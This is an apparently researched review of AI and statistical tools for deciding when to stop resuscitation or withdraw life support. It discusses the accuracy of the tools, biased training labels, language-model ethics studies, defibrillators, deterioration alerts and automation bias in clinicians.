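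The team then turned the four most influential facts into a checklist. It recommends stopping when the patient has had no ROSC before reaching hospital, the crew did not witness the arrest, the patient is older than 68, and the heart shows no electrical activity. The checklist had an AUC of 0.952, so the other seven facts added little. Two of the four criteria come from the universal rule, and age and heart rhythm are new. The software mainly helped to choose the criteria, as regression had done for the Toronto rule.

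| | AI-derived rule | Universal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 99.0% | 95.9% |
| Stop recommendations that were correct | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Missed survivors with good brain function | 58 | about 240 |
| Patients for whom the rule recommends stopping | 80,198 | at least about 90,000 |

The last two figures for the universal rule are calculated from the published percentages. They suggest that the AI-derived rule misses about a quarter as many survivors as the universal rule, but also recommends stopping less often. The 58 survivors it missed are 1.0% of those who survived with good brain function and 0.07% of its stop recommendations. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a service where 8% of patients survived with good brain function, about 0.16% of its stop recommendations would be wrong.

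These results are better than those of the older rules, but the outcome is easier to predict. The study counts a recommendation to stop as correct when the patient survived with severe brain damage, which probably helps explain why the universal rule has a higher specificity here than its pooled 88%. The new rule also relies on age, which British services could not use. The test cases came from the same registry as the training cases, so the study does not show how the rule would perform in another country.

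One advantage of the Japanese data is that crews take nearly everyone to hospital, so the data include few patients who might have survived if the crew had not stopped CPR. But hospital doctors still decide when to end CPR, and they may give up sooner on an elderly patient who arrives without a pulse.

### Pooled accuracy and risk of bias

Most models for cardiac arrest predict outcomes but do not make decisions. *Application of Machine Learning for Patients With Cardiac Arrest* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 studies with 5.7 million cases. Some of the models predict the arrest itself, and the others predict what happens afterward. Some studies count the good outcome as positive and others count the bad one, so the table restates the pooled results in the same terms. These results come from validation data, meaning patients whose data the developers did not use to fit the model.

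| What the models predict | AUC | Patients with the better outcome whom the models identified | Patients with the worse outcome whom the models identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good brain function | 0.86 | 72% | 79% |
| Death | 0.85 | 79% | 83% |
| ROSC | 0.77 | 53% | 88% |

A hospital that stopped treatment whenever these models predicted death would lose about 21% of the patients who would otherwise have survived, even though the models had an AUC of 0.85. The universal rule would lose about 12%, but the two figures come from different groups of patients. The models predicted ROSC only slightly better than an older score, which had an AUC of 0.74 in a large outside test.

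The cut-offs are part of the reason. When a study did not report enough detail, Wei and colleagues could use the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This index gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed survivors and a percentage point of futile continuations. Developers could choose a stricter cut-off for a stopping decision, but the pooled figures do not show how often the models would then recommend stopping.

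Wei and colleagues assessed 208 models and rated 77% of them at high risk of bias because of how the developers had analyzed the data. For 65% of the models, developers had inappropriately deleted cases with missing data. Only 27% of the studies tested a model on outside data. Wei and colleagues rated all the models at low risk of bias in how they assessed outcomes, because the studies used standard definitions. But a standard definition of death includes both patients who die on full treatment and patients who die because doctors withdrew it. A model can therefore get this low-risk rating even if many of its training labels are wrong about who could have recovered.

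A later review, *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Silva, Pretto and colleagues, 2026), covered 59 studies published up to June 2025, 20 of them on prognosis after an arrest, and found similar weaknesses. Few of the 59 clearly reported testing on outside data, and of the four examples the review describes, only one was a model of prognosis. Silva and colleagues sorted the studies into six uses of AI, none of which was advice on when to stop CPR.

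### Ten ways to label an unknown outcome

To learn to predict recovery, a model needs a label for each past patient showing whether they recovered. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) tested what happens when developers have to guess many of these labels. They used data on 2,676 patients from the Pittsburgh center whose cases the expert panel had reviewed. Recovery meant that the patient could follow spoken commands and left hospital alive. The true outcome was known for only 1,026 patients, because the other 1,650 had died after doctors withdrew life support.

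The researchers trained ten random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees. The models differed only in how they handled the 1,650 patients. Four used hospital records alone, and six also used the panel's estimates, which were available from three experts for 1,428 patients. Schoeffer and colleagues converted each expert's answer to the top of its range, so "more than 1% and up to 5%" became 5%.

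Suppose three experts put a patient's chance of recovery at zero, up to 1%, and 1% to 5%, respectively. The table shows what each model would learn about this patient and what its developers would have to assume. The last column gives the share of the 1,650 patients whose predicted chance of recovery was 1% or less. An aid with the customary threshold would recommend withdrawal for these patients.

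| Method | What the model learns about this patient | Assumption | Share at 1% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out withdrawn patients | Nothing | Patients who stayed on treatment are like those who did not | 30.1% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to similar patients who stayed on treatment | Nothing directly | Some patients of every kind stayed on treatment, and the records contain every reason for withdrawal | 31.0% |
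| Treat every withdrawal as correct | 0% chance | No withdrawn patient could have recovered | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar known patient | 0% or 100% | The measure of similarity captures what matters for recovery | 23.4% |
| Use each expert's estimate | 0%, 1% and 5%, with a third of the weight each | All the experts deserve equal weight | 6.7% |
| Use the experts' average | 2% | An average of conflicting views is meaningful | 6.9% |
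| Use the highest estimate | 5% | The most optimistic expert is right | 0.6% |
| Use estimates only where experts agree on which side of 1% the patient falls | Nothing | Experts are right when they agree, and disputed cases add nothing | 10.9% |
| Use estimates only where all experts say 1% or less | Nothing | Experts are right when they agree that recovery is very unlikely | 43.9% |
| The same, with extra weight for underrepresented patients | Nothing directly | As above, and the records contain every reason for withdrawal | 42.7% |

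The models performed almost equally well on patients whose outcome was known, with AUCs from 0.921 to 0.927, so a developer could not have chosen between them using the usual accuracy test. But among the 1,650 patients whose treatment was withdrawn, the model built on the assumption that doctors were right would have recommended withdrawal for about 860, while the model trained on the most optimistic expert's estimates would have done so for about ten.

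For 323 of the 1,650 patients (19.6%), at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, so the disagreement was not only due to some models giving higher chances overall. For 74 patients, at least one model ranked the chance of recovery in the bottom third while another ranked it in the top third. For one patient, the model based on the highest expert estimate gave a chance of over 70%, and the model that copied the most similar patient gave less than 5%. For another patient, these predictions were reversed.

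The 19.6% depends on how many models are compared, since any of the ten can create a conflict. Pairs of models conflicted less often. The pair that conflicted most, on 202 patients, was the model that assumed every withdrawal was correct and the one that copied from similar patients. The three models based on expert estimates, which used each expert's estimate, the average and the highest, never conflicted with each other in this way. A developer might reasonably reject some of the ten methods, such as treating every withdrawal as correct, but the rest would still lead to very different advice. Even without the two most extreme models, the share of patients at or below 1% would range from 6.7% to 43.9%.

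Models trained on the experts' estimates also depart from the experts' views. The panel unanimously put the chance at 1% or less for 36% of its cases, but the models trained on each estimate or on the average did so for only about 7% of patients. Taking the top of each range probably explains part of the gap. For example, estimates of zero, up to 1%, and 1% to 5% give an average of 2%, which is above the threshold.

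### Training on known outcomes and expert estimates together

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) tried to make the choice between these methods explicit. It used data on 2,497 patients from the same kind of registry. Of these, 1,068 were "certain" cases with a known outcome, and 726 of them had recovered, meaning they regained consciousness and left hospital alive, even if severely disabled. The other 1,429 were "uncertain" cases from the expert panel's study, in which at least three experts had estimated each patient's chance of recovery.

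For the certain cases, Shen and colleagues scored the model with the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise). A lower Brier score is better. For the uncertain cases, they measured the average gap between the model's prediction and the experts' average estimate.

Their main model is a small neural network that uses nine facts available early in a patient's care, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain. Training minimizes a combined penalty:

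L = L(certain) + λ × L(experts).

L(certain) penalizes wrong predictions for patients with known outcomes, and L(experts) penalizes distance from the experts' average estimate for the uncertain cases. If λ is zero, the experts' estimates have no effect, and a larger λ pulls the model's predictions closer to them. A second setting gives extra weight to patients known not to have recovered, because they have the most influence on the model's low predictions, and the uncertain cases probably belong in that range. The team tried 42 combinations of the two settings, and also several standard models.

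| Model | AUC, certain cases | Brier score, certain cases | Gap from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate pull toward the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong pull toward the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

Training the model to agree with the experts hardly changed its AUC but did change its predictions. When trained only on known outcomes, the model differed from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points on the uncertain cases, mostly because its predictions were much more optimistic. When training gave heavy weight to the experts' estimates, the gap fell to 5 points, but the model then badly underestimated the chances of patients who had in fact recovered.

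This reduces accuracy, as the Brier scores show. Of the patients whose outcomes were certain, 68% recovered, so a model that gave every patient a 68% chance of recovery would have a Brier score of 0.22. The moderately adjusted model did slightly worse than that, and the strongly adjusted one did far worse. A standard model trained on the experts' average did better, with a Brier score of 0.173 and a gap of 0.164, but it still lost accuracy on known outcomes. No method was best on both measures.

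A small gap between a model's estimates and the experts' can also be misleading. The panel's median estimate was below 1%, so a model that gave almost everyone a very low chance would come close to the experts without distinguishing between patients. The strong model moved in that direction, giving low probabilities even to the 225 patients whom every expert had put above 1%. The moderate model separated those patients somewhat from the 518 whom every expert had put at 1% or less. If a hospital used the strong model with a low threshold, some of the 225 would be most at risk of a mistaken recommendation to stop.

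### Why a high AUC cannot certify a recommendation to stop

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it would stay the same if a developer divided every predicted chance of recovery by ten. But a prediction of 8% would become 0.8%, and an aid that recommends stopping below 1% would switch from continuing to stopping. Developers can normally correct such errors by comparing predictions with outcomes, but when treatment was withdrawn, they do not know whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment.

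Patients with known outcomes are also the wrong group to test on. Patients stay on treatment mostly because their doctors see some hope, and 68% of those with known outcomes in Shen and colleagues' data recovered. A stopping aid would have its greatest effect on patients who look more like the uncertain cases. A model could be excellent at distinguishing a patient who is about to wake from one with fatal brain damage and still be badly wrong about patients in between.

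Even if the two groups were alike, that study would have too few patients to establish a very low error rate. Only 342 had a known poor outcome. If a model recommended stopping for all 342 and for none of the patients who recovered, the true error rate among its stop recommendations could still be as high as 0.9% by the rule of three, just under the customary 1% threshold. If it identified only half of the 342, the limit would be 1.8%. Showing a lower error rate requires either many more patients or counting deaths after treatment was withdrawn as correct predictions.

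### Whether statistics or expert labels can repair the problem

One proposed correction gives more weight to patients whose outcomes are known and who most resemble those whose treatment was withdrawn. If the records suggest that a patient who stayed on treatment had only a one-in-ten chance of doing so, that patient counts ten times. This works if some patients of every kind stayed on treatment and the records include everything that affected the decision. Schoeffer and colleagues found that neither condition held in their data. Doctors almost always withdrew treatment from patients with clear signs of a poor outlook, and they acted on information from families that was missing from the records.

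Weighting made little difference. It raised the share of withdrawn patients at or below the 1% threshold only from 30.1% to 31.0%. In Shen and colleagues' tests, it narrowed the gap between the models and the experts by only 0.003 to 0.015, depending on the model, and slightly worsened the Brier score. Weighting probably helped so little because it can only give more weight to patients who stayed on treatment, and some kinds of patients never did.

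Expert estimates have a much larger effect because they add information about the missing patients. But a model that comes closer to the experts' estimates is better only if the experts are right. Averaging their answers hides how often they disagreed about the 1% threshold. Shared pessimism would be harder to detect than disagreement, and the comparison with Korean and Italian patients gives some reason to suspect it. If the panel was too pessimistic, the model closest to its estimates could miss the most survivors.

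Shen and colleagues converted each range the experts gave into a number by taking its top. When they used the bottom or middle instead, without retraining the models, the gaps changed by at most a few percentage points, and models that used expert estimates still came closer to the experts. They do not claim to have found the true chances of recovery or to have solved the problem of unknown outcomes.

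Comparing a model's predictions with what happened to similar patients would be a better test than checking whether it agrees with a panel. Records from places where doctors rarely withdraw life support could provide those outcomes, although differences in patients and treatment would complicate the comparison. If a model gave Korean patients a 1% chance of recovery and they went on to recover, that would reveal an error that can't be detected in Pittsburgh patients whose life support was withdrawn.

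Schoeffer and colleagues propose changing what an aid predicts. It could report how experts judged similar cases, or warn doctors to seek a second opinion when equally defensible models disagree. Such a warning would cover the 323 patients for whom their ten models gave conflicting predictions. The advice for other patients could still be unsafe, because models that share a gap in their training data can agree on a wrong prediction. The researchers also want developers to report how they constructed their labels, why they chose that method, and which assumptions they could not verify.

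### Models that copy doctors' choices

Another approach avoids the problem of unknown outcomes by predicting doctors' choices, which researchers can always observe. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) built such a model from the choices of 36 intensive care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals, out of 75 invited. Each doctor considered 25 invented cases and chose whether to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it, giving 900 choices in total.

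The model gives each option a score, which is a constant plus a weight for each of 12 facts about the patient. Withdrawal has a score of zero. The predicted share of doctors choosing an option is

P(option) = e^score(option) ÷ the sum of e^score over all three options.

A doctor enters the facts and sees, for example, that 9% of colleagues would continue. Colors show which facts favor each choice. The most important facts were age, the values of the patient or family, expected heart and lung damage, and frailty. The doctors tended to choose the one-week trial when the outlook was uncertain, so that choice worked much like a recommendation to continue for now.

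The published weights show the doctors' priorities. Each additional 15 years of age multiplies the odds of continuing, rather than withdrawing, by about 0.16. Expecting severe neurological disability, rather than little or none, multiplies them by about 0.25. The central estimates therefore give 15 years of age more weight than severe neurological disability, though the estimate for disability is imprecise. Seeing this could prompt doctors to ask whether they agree with it, which is harder to do with an ordinary prediction model.

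However, a doctor has to forecast the patient's neurological damage and enter it into the model. If that forecast is too pessimistic, the model will show how many colleagues would withdraw treatment based on the same mistake. This matters especially after cardiac arrest, where the forecast is the hardest part. The invented cases also did not name a disease, and the model treats the decision as made once, although doctors revisit it daily.

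Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the system may reinforce majority opinion, which is partly why it shows percentages instead of advice. But with 36 doctors, 9% is about three people, and the majority opinion at two Dutch hospitals may not be the majority opinion elsewhere. Four of the researchers own, co-founded or work for the company that developed the technology.

Outcome models can also copy doctors' choices. Shen and colleagues note that if developers count every uncertain case as a poor outcome, the model largely learns when doctors used to limit treatment. Its output would still look like a patient's chance of recovery. When a model's percentage is openly based on colleagues' choices, users can at least tell what it means.

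### Language models and ethical dilemmas

A user can describe a case to a general-purpose language model and ask for an answer without needing a registry. GPT-4 ranked the Swiss patients' risk of death about as well as established medical scores, but a decision to stop also depends on values. Researchers have begun to test how consistently language models handle such decisions.

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, wrote 60 short dilemmas from medicine, research and public health. They asked five models released in 2025 or earlier for a yes-or-no answer on whether to take the action proposed in each dilemma, and repeated each question three times. Depending on the model, all three answers matched in 85% to 100% of cases. Agreement between models was lower, with two models picked at random giving the same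 answer 79% of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.55 between models.

The five models disagreed on 27 of the 59 dilemmas that all of them answered. Much of this came from Llama-3-8B, a small model that answered yes much less often than the others and was alone in its answer in 13 cases. The other four still disagreed on 14 of the 59, or about a quarter. The models nevertheless reported high confidence, with medians from 0.75 to 0.95. Giving the same answer every time is weak evidence that a model's advice is sound, since another model may just as reliably give the opposite answer.

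The format also gave the models no option to defer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer one dilemma in all three runs, and the researchers recorded this as a missing answer. The dilemmas had a median length of 18 words and gave far less information than a doctor would have about a real patient. Mitsuyama and colleagues set no correct answers and kept demographic details to a minimum, so their results do not show which models were right or whether any model treated groups of patients unfairly.

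*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* compared language models with a panel of physicians on 44 cases about patient autonomy, seven of which concerned refusal of treatment. The physicians agreed well with each other (kappa 0.77), and so did the models (0.73). But the models agreed poorly with the physicians' consensus, with kappas of 0.32 for ChatGPT, 0.14 for LLaMA and 0 for Gemini. A hospital that treated agreement among several models as confirmation could therefore be relying on a view its own doctors do not share.

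After the researchers adjusted the models to match the panel, kappa rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. Developers can therefore teach a model a particular panel's views, but, as with the recovery estimates, the result depends on whom they choose for the panel.

Transplant cases can test what a model does when neither option is clearly better. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' choices between patients who needed a kidney with people's preferences. The models weighted some patient characteristics very differently from people. They also rarely expressed indecision, even when the researchers offered them a coin flip, whereas people did. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) reports that chatbots choose kidney recipients faster and more confidently than doctors, but with less nuance.

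Dickerson and colleagues found that further training on a few examples often brought the models closer to human choices and made them express indecision more appropriately. In kidney allocation, one patient will receive the organ whichever way the decision goes, so a coin flip can be fair between two people with equal claims. A coin flip would be a bad way to decide whether to stop CPR, where the equivalent of indecision is to continue for now or to hand the decision to a person. Developers would have to train and test a model on when to do each.

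## Trials and deployments of AI advice

A model that is accurate on past patients may not help new ones, because clinicians may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Trials and hospital deployments can show whether patients benefit. The systems differ in how much they leave to people. A defibrillator determines by itself whether a shock is needed, a ward alert calls a team to the bedside, and a mortality prediction appears on a screen for a doctor to use or disregard. Developers built nearly all of these systems to get patients more care, so the results are only indirect evidence about advice to stop treatment.

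### Machines that decide whether to shock

The automated external defibrillator (AED) leaves the fewest decisions to people. It records the heart's electrical activity through two pads on the chest, classifies the rhythm within seconds, and advises a shock or tells rescuers to continue CPR. On many models a rescuer still presses the shock button, but nobody expects a bystander to check its classification of the rhythm.

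The American Heart Association set accuracy goals for automated external defibrillators (AEDs) in 1997 and, according to HMP Global Learning Network, did not revise them when it updated its defibrillation guidelines in 2005. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) measured how well one device met those goals. The study used recordings from 285 patients whom the Paris Fire Brigade had treated and whose first reading showed a rhythm that a shock can treat. The researchers compared the device's results with three emergency physicians' classifications of the rhythms. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

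| Rhythm | Correct advice | Accuracy goal | Accuracy in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic electrical activity) | Shock | Over 90% | 94.9% (657 of 692) |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 100% (16 of 16) |
| Asystole | No shock | Over 95% | 99.7% (617 of 619) |
| Other organized rhythms | No shock | Over 95% | 99.3% (1,077 of 1,085) |

The device wrongly advised against a shock in 5% of the cases that needed one, and wrongly advised a shock in 10 of the 1,720 cases (0.6%) that did not. Sixteen readings of a normal rhythm are too few to show that it meets the 99% goal. The goals allow more missed shocks than unnecessary ones, which makes sense because the device can check again two minutes later.

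A wrong "no shock" can still lead to deaths. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,723 Dutch patients with ventricular fibrillation whose collapse someone had witnessed. With each additional minute between the emergency call and the first shock, the chance of leaving hospital alive was 6% lower in relative terms. About half survived, so if the delay itself caused the difference, waiting another two minutes would lead to about 6 more deaths per 100 such patients. If crews followed a wrong recommendation to stop for all 100, the 50 who could have survived would die.

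Chest compressions disturb the electrical signal, so most AEDs analyze the rhythm only every two minutes, during a pause. The Paris device also takes readings during compressions, starting one minute after a shock, because about four in five hearts that go back into fibrillation do so within the first minute. If a reading during compressions indicates a shock, rescuers pause for a second analysis on a clean signal. The readings during compressions wrongly indicated a shock in 117 of 1,465 cases, and the second analysis corrected 114 of these errors. The device caused at least one unnecessary pause, typically of 10 seconds, for 28% of patients.

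A stopping aid could work the same way, making a first estimate from the available data and a second from better data before anyone acts. Repeating the tests also reduced false alarms in the German coma cohort. But a second analysis can correct the first only if treatment has continued in the meantime.

Repetition also helps less when a device keeps making the same mistake. In *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children in cardiac arrest, the device missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms. Seven of the nine misses were among the 12 rhythms that were either very weak fibrillation or a fast rhythm called ventricular tachycardia. The error was often recoverable. The misses affected seven children, of whom five regained a pulse before reaching hospital and two are known to have gone home.

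If a defibrillator misses a treatable rhythm, the mistake might be harder to correct for an adult whose crew used a stopping rule. The universal rule recommends continuing if the patient has had a shock. If the defibrillator repeatedly missed the rhythm, the patient would have had no shock, and the crew would lose a reason to continue. Nobody has counted how often this happens, but a mistake that one machine could have corrected might become permanent when another recommendation depends on it.

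### Alerts that bring a team to the bedside

Many hospitals have a rapid response team of critical care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards when their condition worsens. Nurses traditionally call the team, often guided by a simple score based on vital signs. Newer software continuously calculates the risk that a patient will get worse and can notify the team directly.

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, software that updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. The group first tried it at one hospital and adjusted it because it gave too many alerts. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group settled on three tiers, with a red alert for scores of 60 or more out of 100, and sent the alerts to the rapid response team instead of the patient's own doctor or bedside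 nurse.

A 2026 study of the system in *NEJM AI* covers 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health reports in *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* that the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the alerts began. Rapid response activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays, so staff still made their own choice about most patients. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

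The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after the researchers adjusted for differences in risk between patients. That corresponds to about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. There were about 12 more activations per 100, so if the extra calls explained the whole improvement, more than one in four of them would have had to save a life. That proportion seems too high, though some patients may also have benefited because the team came sooner.

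Other changes probably helped. The researchers credit the combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts and automatic notifications. The group's chief medical officer, Andy Anderson, says in Southwick (2026), *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that the hospitals also reorganized their response teams to have a full team available around the clock. A hospital that installed the software without the extra cover might benefit much less. Anderson also says that doctors and nurses make the final decision.

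*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a Korean trial that followed 35,627 admissions to the general wards of one university hospital in 2023. The software used four vital signs to estimate each patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours, and gave an alert when its score reached 95 out of 100. It gave alerts in 2,906 admissions. Staff could choose whether to respond, and in 1,409 of these admissions (48.4%) they reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours.

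| | Staff responded within 24 hours (1,409) | Staff did not respond (1,497) |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest on the ward | 15 (1.1%) | 31 (2.1%) |
| Death in hospital | 24 (1.7%) | 41 (2.7%) |

After adjustment for age, department and other factors, the risk of cardiac arrest was 46% lower when staff responded. But Park and colleagues grouped patients by whether staff responded, not at random. The response team worked only on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., and many patients in the no-response group came in outside those hours. Patients in that group were also older, though their vital signs at the time of the alert were slightly better by the usual score. The researchers could not collect data on other illnesses, which might have influenced both the response and the outcome.

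The 24-hour window may also have distorted the result. A patient who went into cardiac arrest an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, would seem to belong in the second group. That would make responding look protective even if it did nothing. Only 46 patients had an arrest on the ward, so moving eight of them from the second group to the first would erase the difference. Park and colleagues found that a hidden factor could fully explain their result only if it were associated with about a threefold difference in both response and cardiac arrest. A 1.5-fold difference in each would be enough to make the result statistically uncertain. Several researchers work for the company that makes the software. A trial that randomizes the order in which hospitals start using it is under way.

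The alerts came before 46 of the 70 cardiac arrests on the wards, but there were 63 alerted admissions for every arrest. A hospital can tolerate that ratio because an unnecessary visit only takes some staff time. The trial excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders and those who had discontinued treatment, so it cannot show whether alerts influenced decisions to forgo resuscitation or stop treatment.

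Two studies with stronger designs suggest that alerts can help. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) tested the Epic index at Stanford Hospital, where a score of 65 prompted the nurse and doctor to hold a short, structured discussion. At that threshold, only about one alert in five was correct, and the index detected about one deterioration in five. Using a method called regression discontinuity, the researchers compared patients just above 65 with patients just below it, who were almost equally ill but had no alert. Patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation of care, such as a move to intensive care.

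Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) randomized 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use a system called CONCERN or not. CONCERN analyzes nurses' records on the theory that nurses watch and write about a patient more when they are worried, so it partly passes on human judgment. NEJM Journal Watch reports in-hospital death rates of 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, or one death avoided for every 250 admissions. Because whole units were randomized, whether staff responded to the system did not determine which group a patient was in.

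More attention can also lead to decisions to limit treatment. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas of a British hospital before and after it began sending abnormal vital signs automatically to its response team. The number of patients with do-not-resuscitate orders rose from 99 of 2,139 to 135 of 2,263, while deaths fell from 173 to 147. An alert that brings experienced staff to the bedside may lead them to treat a patient more aggressively or to recognize that resuscitation would not help. The study was not randomized, so some of the change may be due to differences between the two groups of patients.

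### Alerts to emergency call-takers

An emergency call-taker who recognizes a cardiac arrest can send the right crew and coach the caller through CPR. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Copenhagen of software that listened to the calls and flagged suspected arrests. The software flagged 5,242 of 169,049 calls, and call-takers saw an alert for about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random.

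Among the flagged calls that were cardiac arrests, call-takers recognized 93.1% with the alert (296 of 318) and 90.5% without it (304 of 336). The difference could easily be due to chance. Yet across all calls, the software alone identified 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for call-takers without alerts.

A more sensitive machine did not help call-takers much, partly because they already recognized most of the arrests it flagged. They also had some reason to discount its alerts, since more than four in five were wrong, while more than half of the call-takers' own suspicions were correct. Tests on recordings had suggested a larger benefit than the trial showed. The same could happen with a stopping aid, whose advice would matter only when it changed what a crew did.

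### Predictions of death that prompt a conversation

Hospitals have also tested using predictions of death to prompt conversations about what patients want. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial at nine cancer clinics in Pennsylvania, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. A model identified patients with at least a 10% chance of dying within six months. Clinicians received a weekly list of up to six of these patients, feedback on how often they and their colleagues had these conversations, and a text message on the day of the appointment. The clinics started using this system at different times, in random order.

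When clinicians received the prompts, they discussed goals and wishes with 15.2% of the patients the model had identified as high-risk, compared with 3.6% when they did not. Even with the prompts, most of these patients had no such conversation. Clinicians could opt out of any message, and a patient near the 10% cut-off was much more likely to survive the next six months than to die.

Manz and colleagues published a longer follow-up in 2023. Among patients who died, the share who had chemotherapy or another systemic cancer treatment in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The prompts did not change how many entered hospice, died in hospital or spent their last weeks in intensive care. Doctors generally regard cancer treatment in the last days of life as a sign of poor care, so the fall looks like an improvement. But the measure covers only people who died, so it cannot show whether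 anyone gave up a treatment that would have given them more time.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomized 39 doctors in Taiwan who treated 15,965 patients. One group received an alert when software analyzing a patient's heart tracing predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of their patients had died, compared with 4.3% of the other doctors' patients. The alerts led to more intensive care for high-risk patients, and the benefit was concentrated among them.

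The models in both trials estimated the risk of dying, but in one trial the predictions led to conversations and somewhat less treatment, and in the other to closer care and fewer deaths. The effect of a prediction depends on what the hospital has told its staff to use it for. The Taiwanese alerts reached doctors while patients could still be treated. If the hospital had presented a high risk as a sign that treatment was futile, some of the patients who lived might have died.

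### Whether clinicians catch a wrong recommendation

Hospitals usually address the risk of bad AI advice by requiring a person to review it. Whether this works depends on how often reviewers notice wrong advice. To measure this, researchers write short patient descriptions, called vignettes, attach deliberately faulty AI advice to some of them, and compare clinicians' answers.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians nine cases of sudden breathing failure and asked them to estimate the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. A standard model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the model also highlighted the areas of the X-ray it had used.

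The researchers also built systematically biased models, including one that always favored pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Seeing a biased model's predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Highlighting the parts of the image the model relied on made the fault visible, because those parts were irrelevant, but accuracy was still 9.1 points lower and the improvement was not statistically significant. The biased models lowered accuracy several times as much as the good ones raised it. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be biased in this way.

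Training doctors to use AI may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Half received advice from a chatbot with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half received advice without those errors. All of the doctors were free to ignore the advice, but diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% in the first group and 84.9% in the second.

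Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves and to stop looking for evidence against it. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems because the system did not flag them. In a review of earlier studies, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found that people given wrong advice by a decision aid were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people without the aid.

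Experience gives partial protection against wrong AI advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, and told them that a category shown on the screen came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the category was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

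Suppose an aid wrongly recommends stopping for 125 of every 1,000 people who could survive, as the universal rule does in pooled studies. If a reviewer caught 80% of those errors, 25 people would die as a result. If the reviewer caught only 20%, as the least experienced radiologists did with mammograms, 100 would die. Mammography is a very different task, so these numbers only illustrate how much depends on the reviewer. A hospital that assumed its reviewers caught 80% of errors when they caught 20% would underestimate these deaths by a factor of four.

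Reviewers would probably find it especially hard to catch a wrong recommendation to stop if it matched their own leanings. English paramedics said they treated younger patients for longer, so they might not be surprised by a model that underestimated older patients' chances.

However, clinicians do not always defer to automated advice. Call-takers in Copenhagen barely changed what they did, half of the Korean alerts led to no response, and ambulance crews in Ontario overrode a simple rule in a third of the cases in which it recommended stopping. Those crews faced a distressed family and were not in the habit of stopping, whereas participants in the vignette experiments were reading about a patient on a screen. Automation bias may therefore be weaker at a roadside than in an intensive care unit, where a doctor has time to read a probability and must make a difficult judgment anyway. This is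 a guess, because none of these experiments concerned prognosis or withdrawal of life support.

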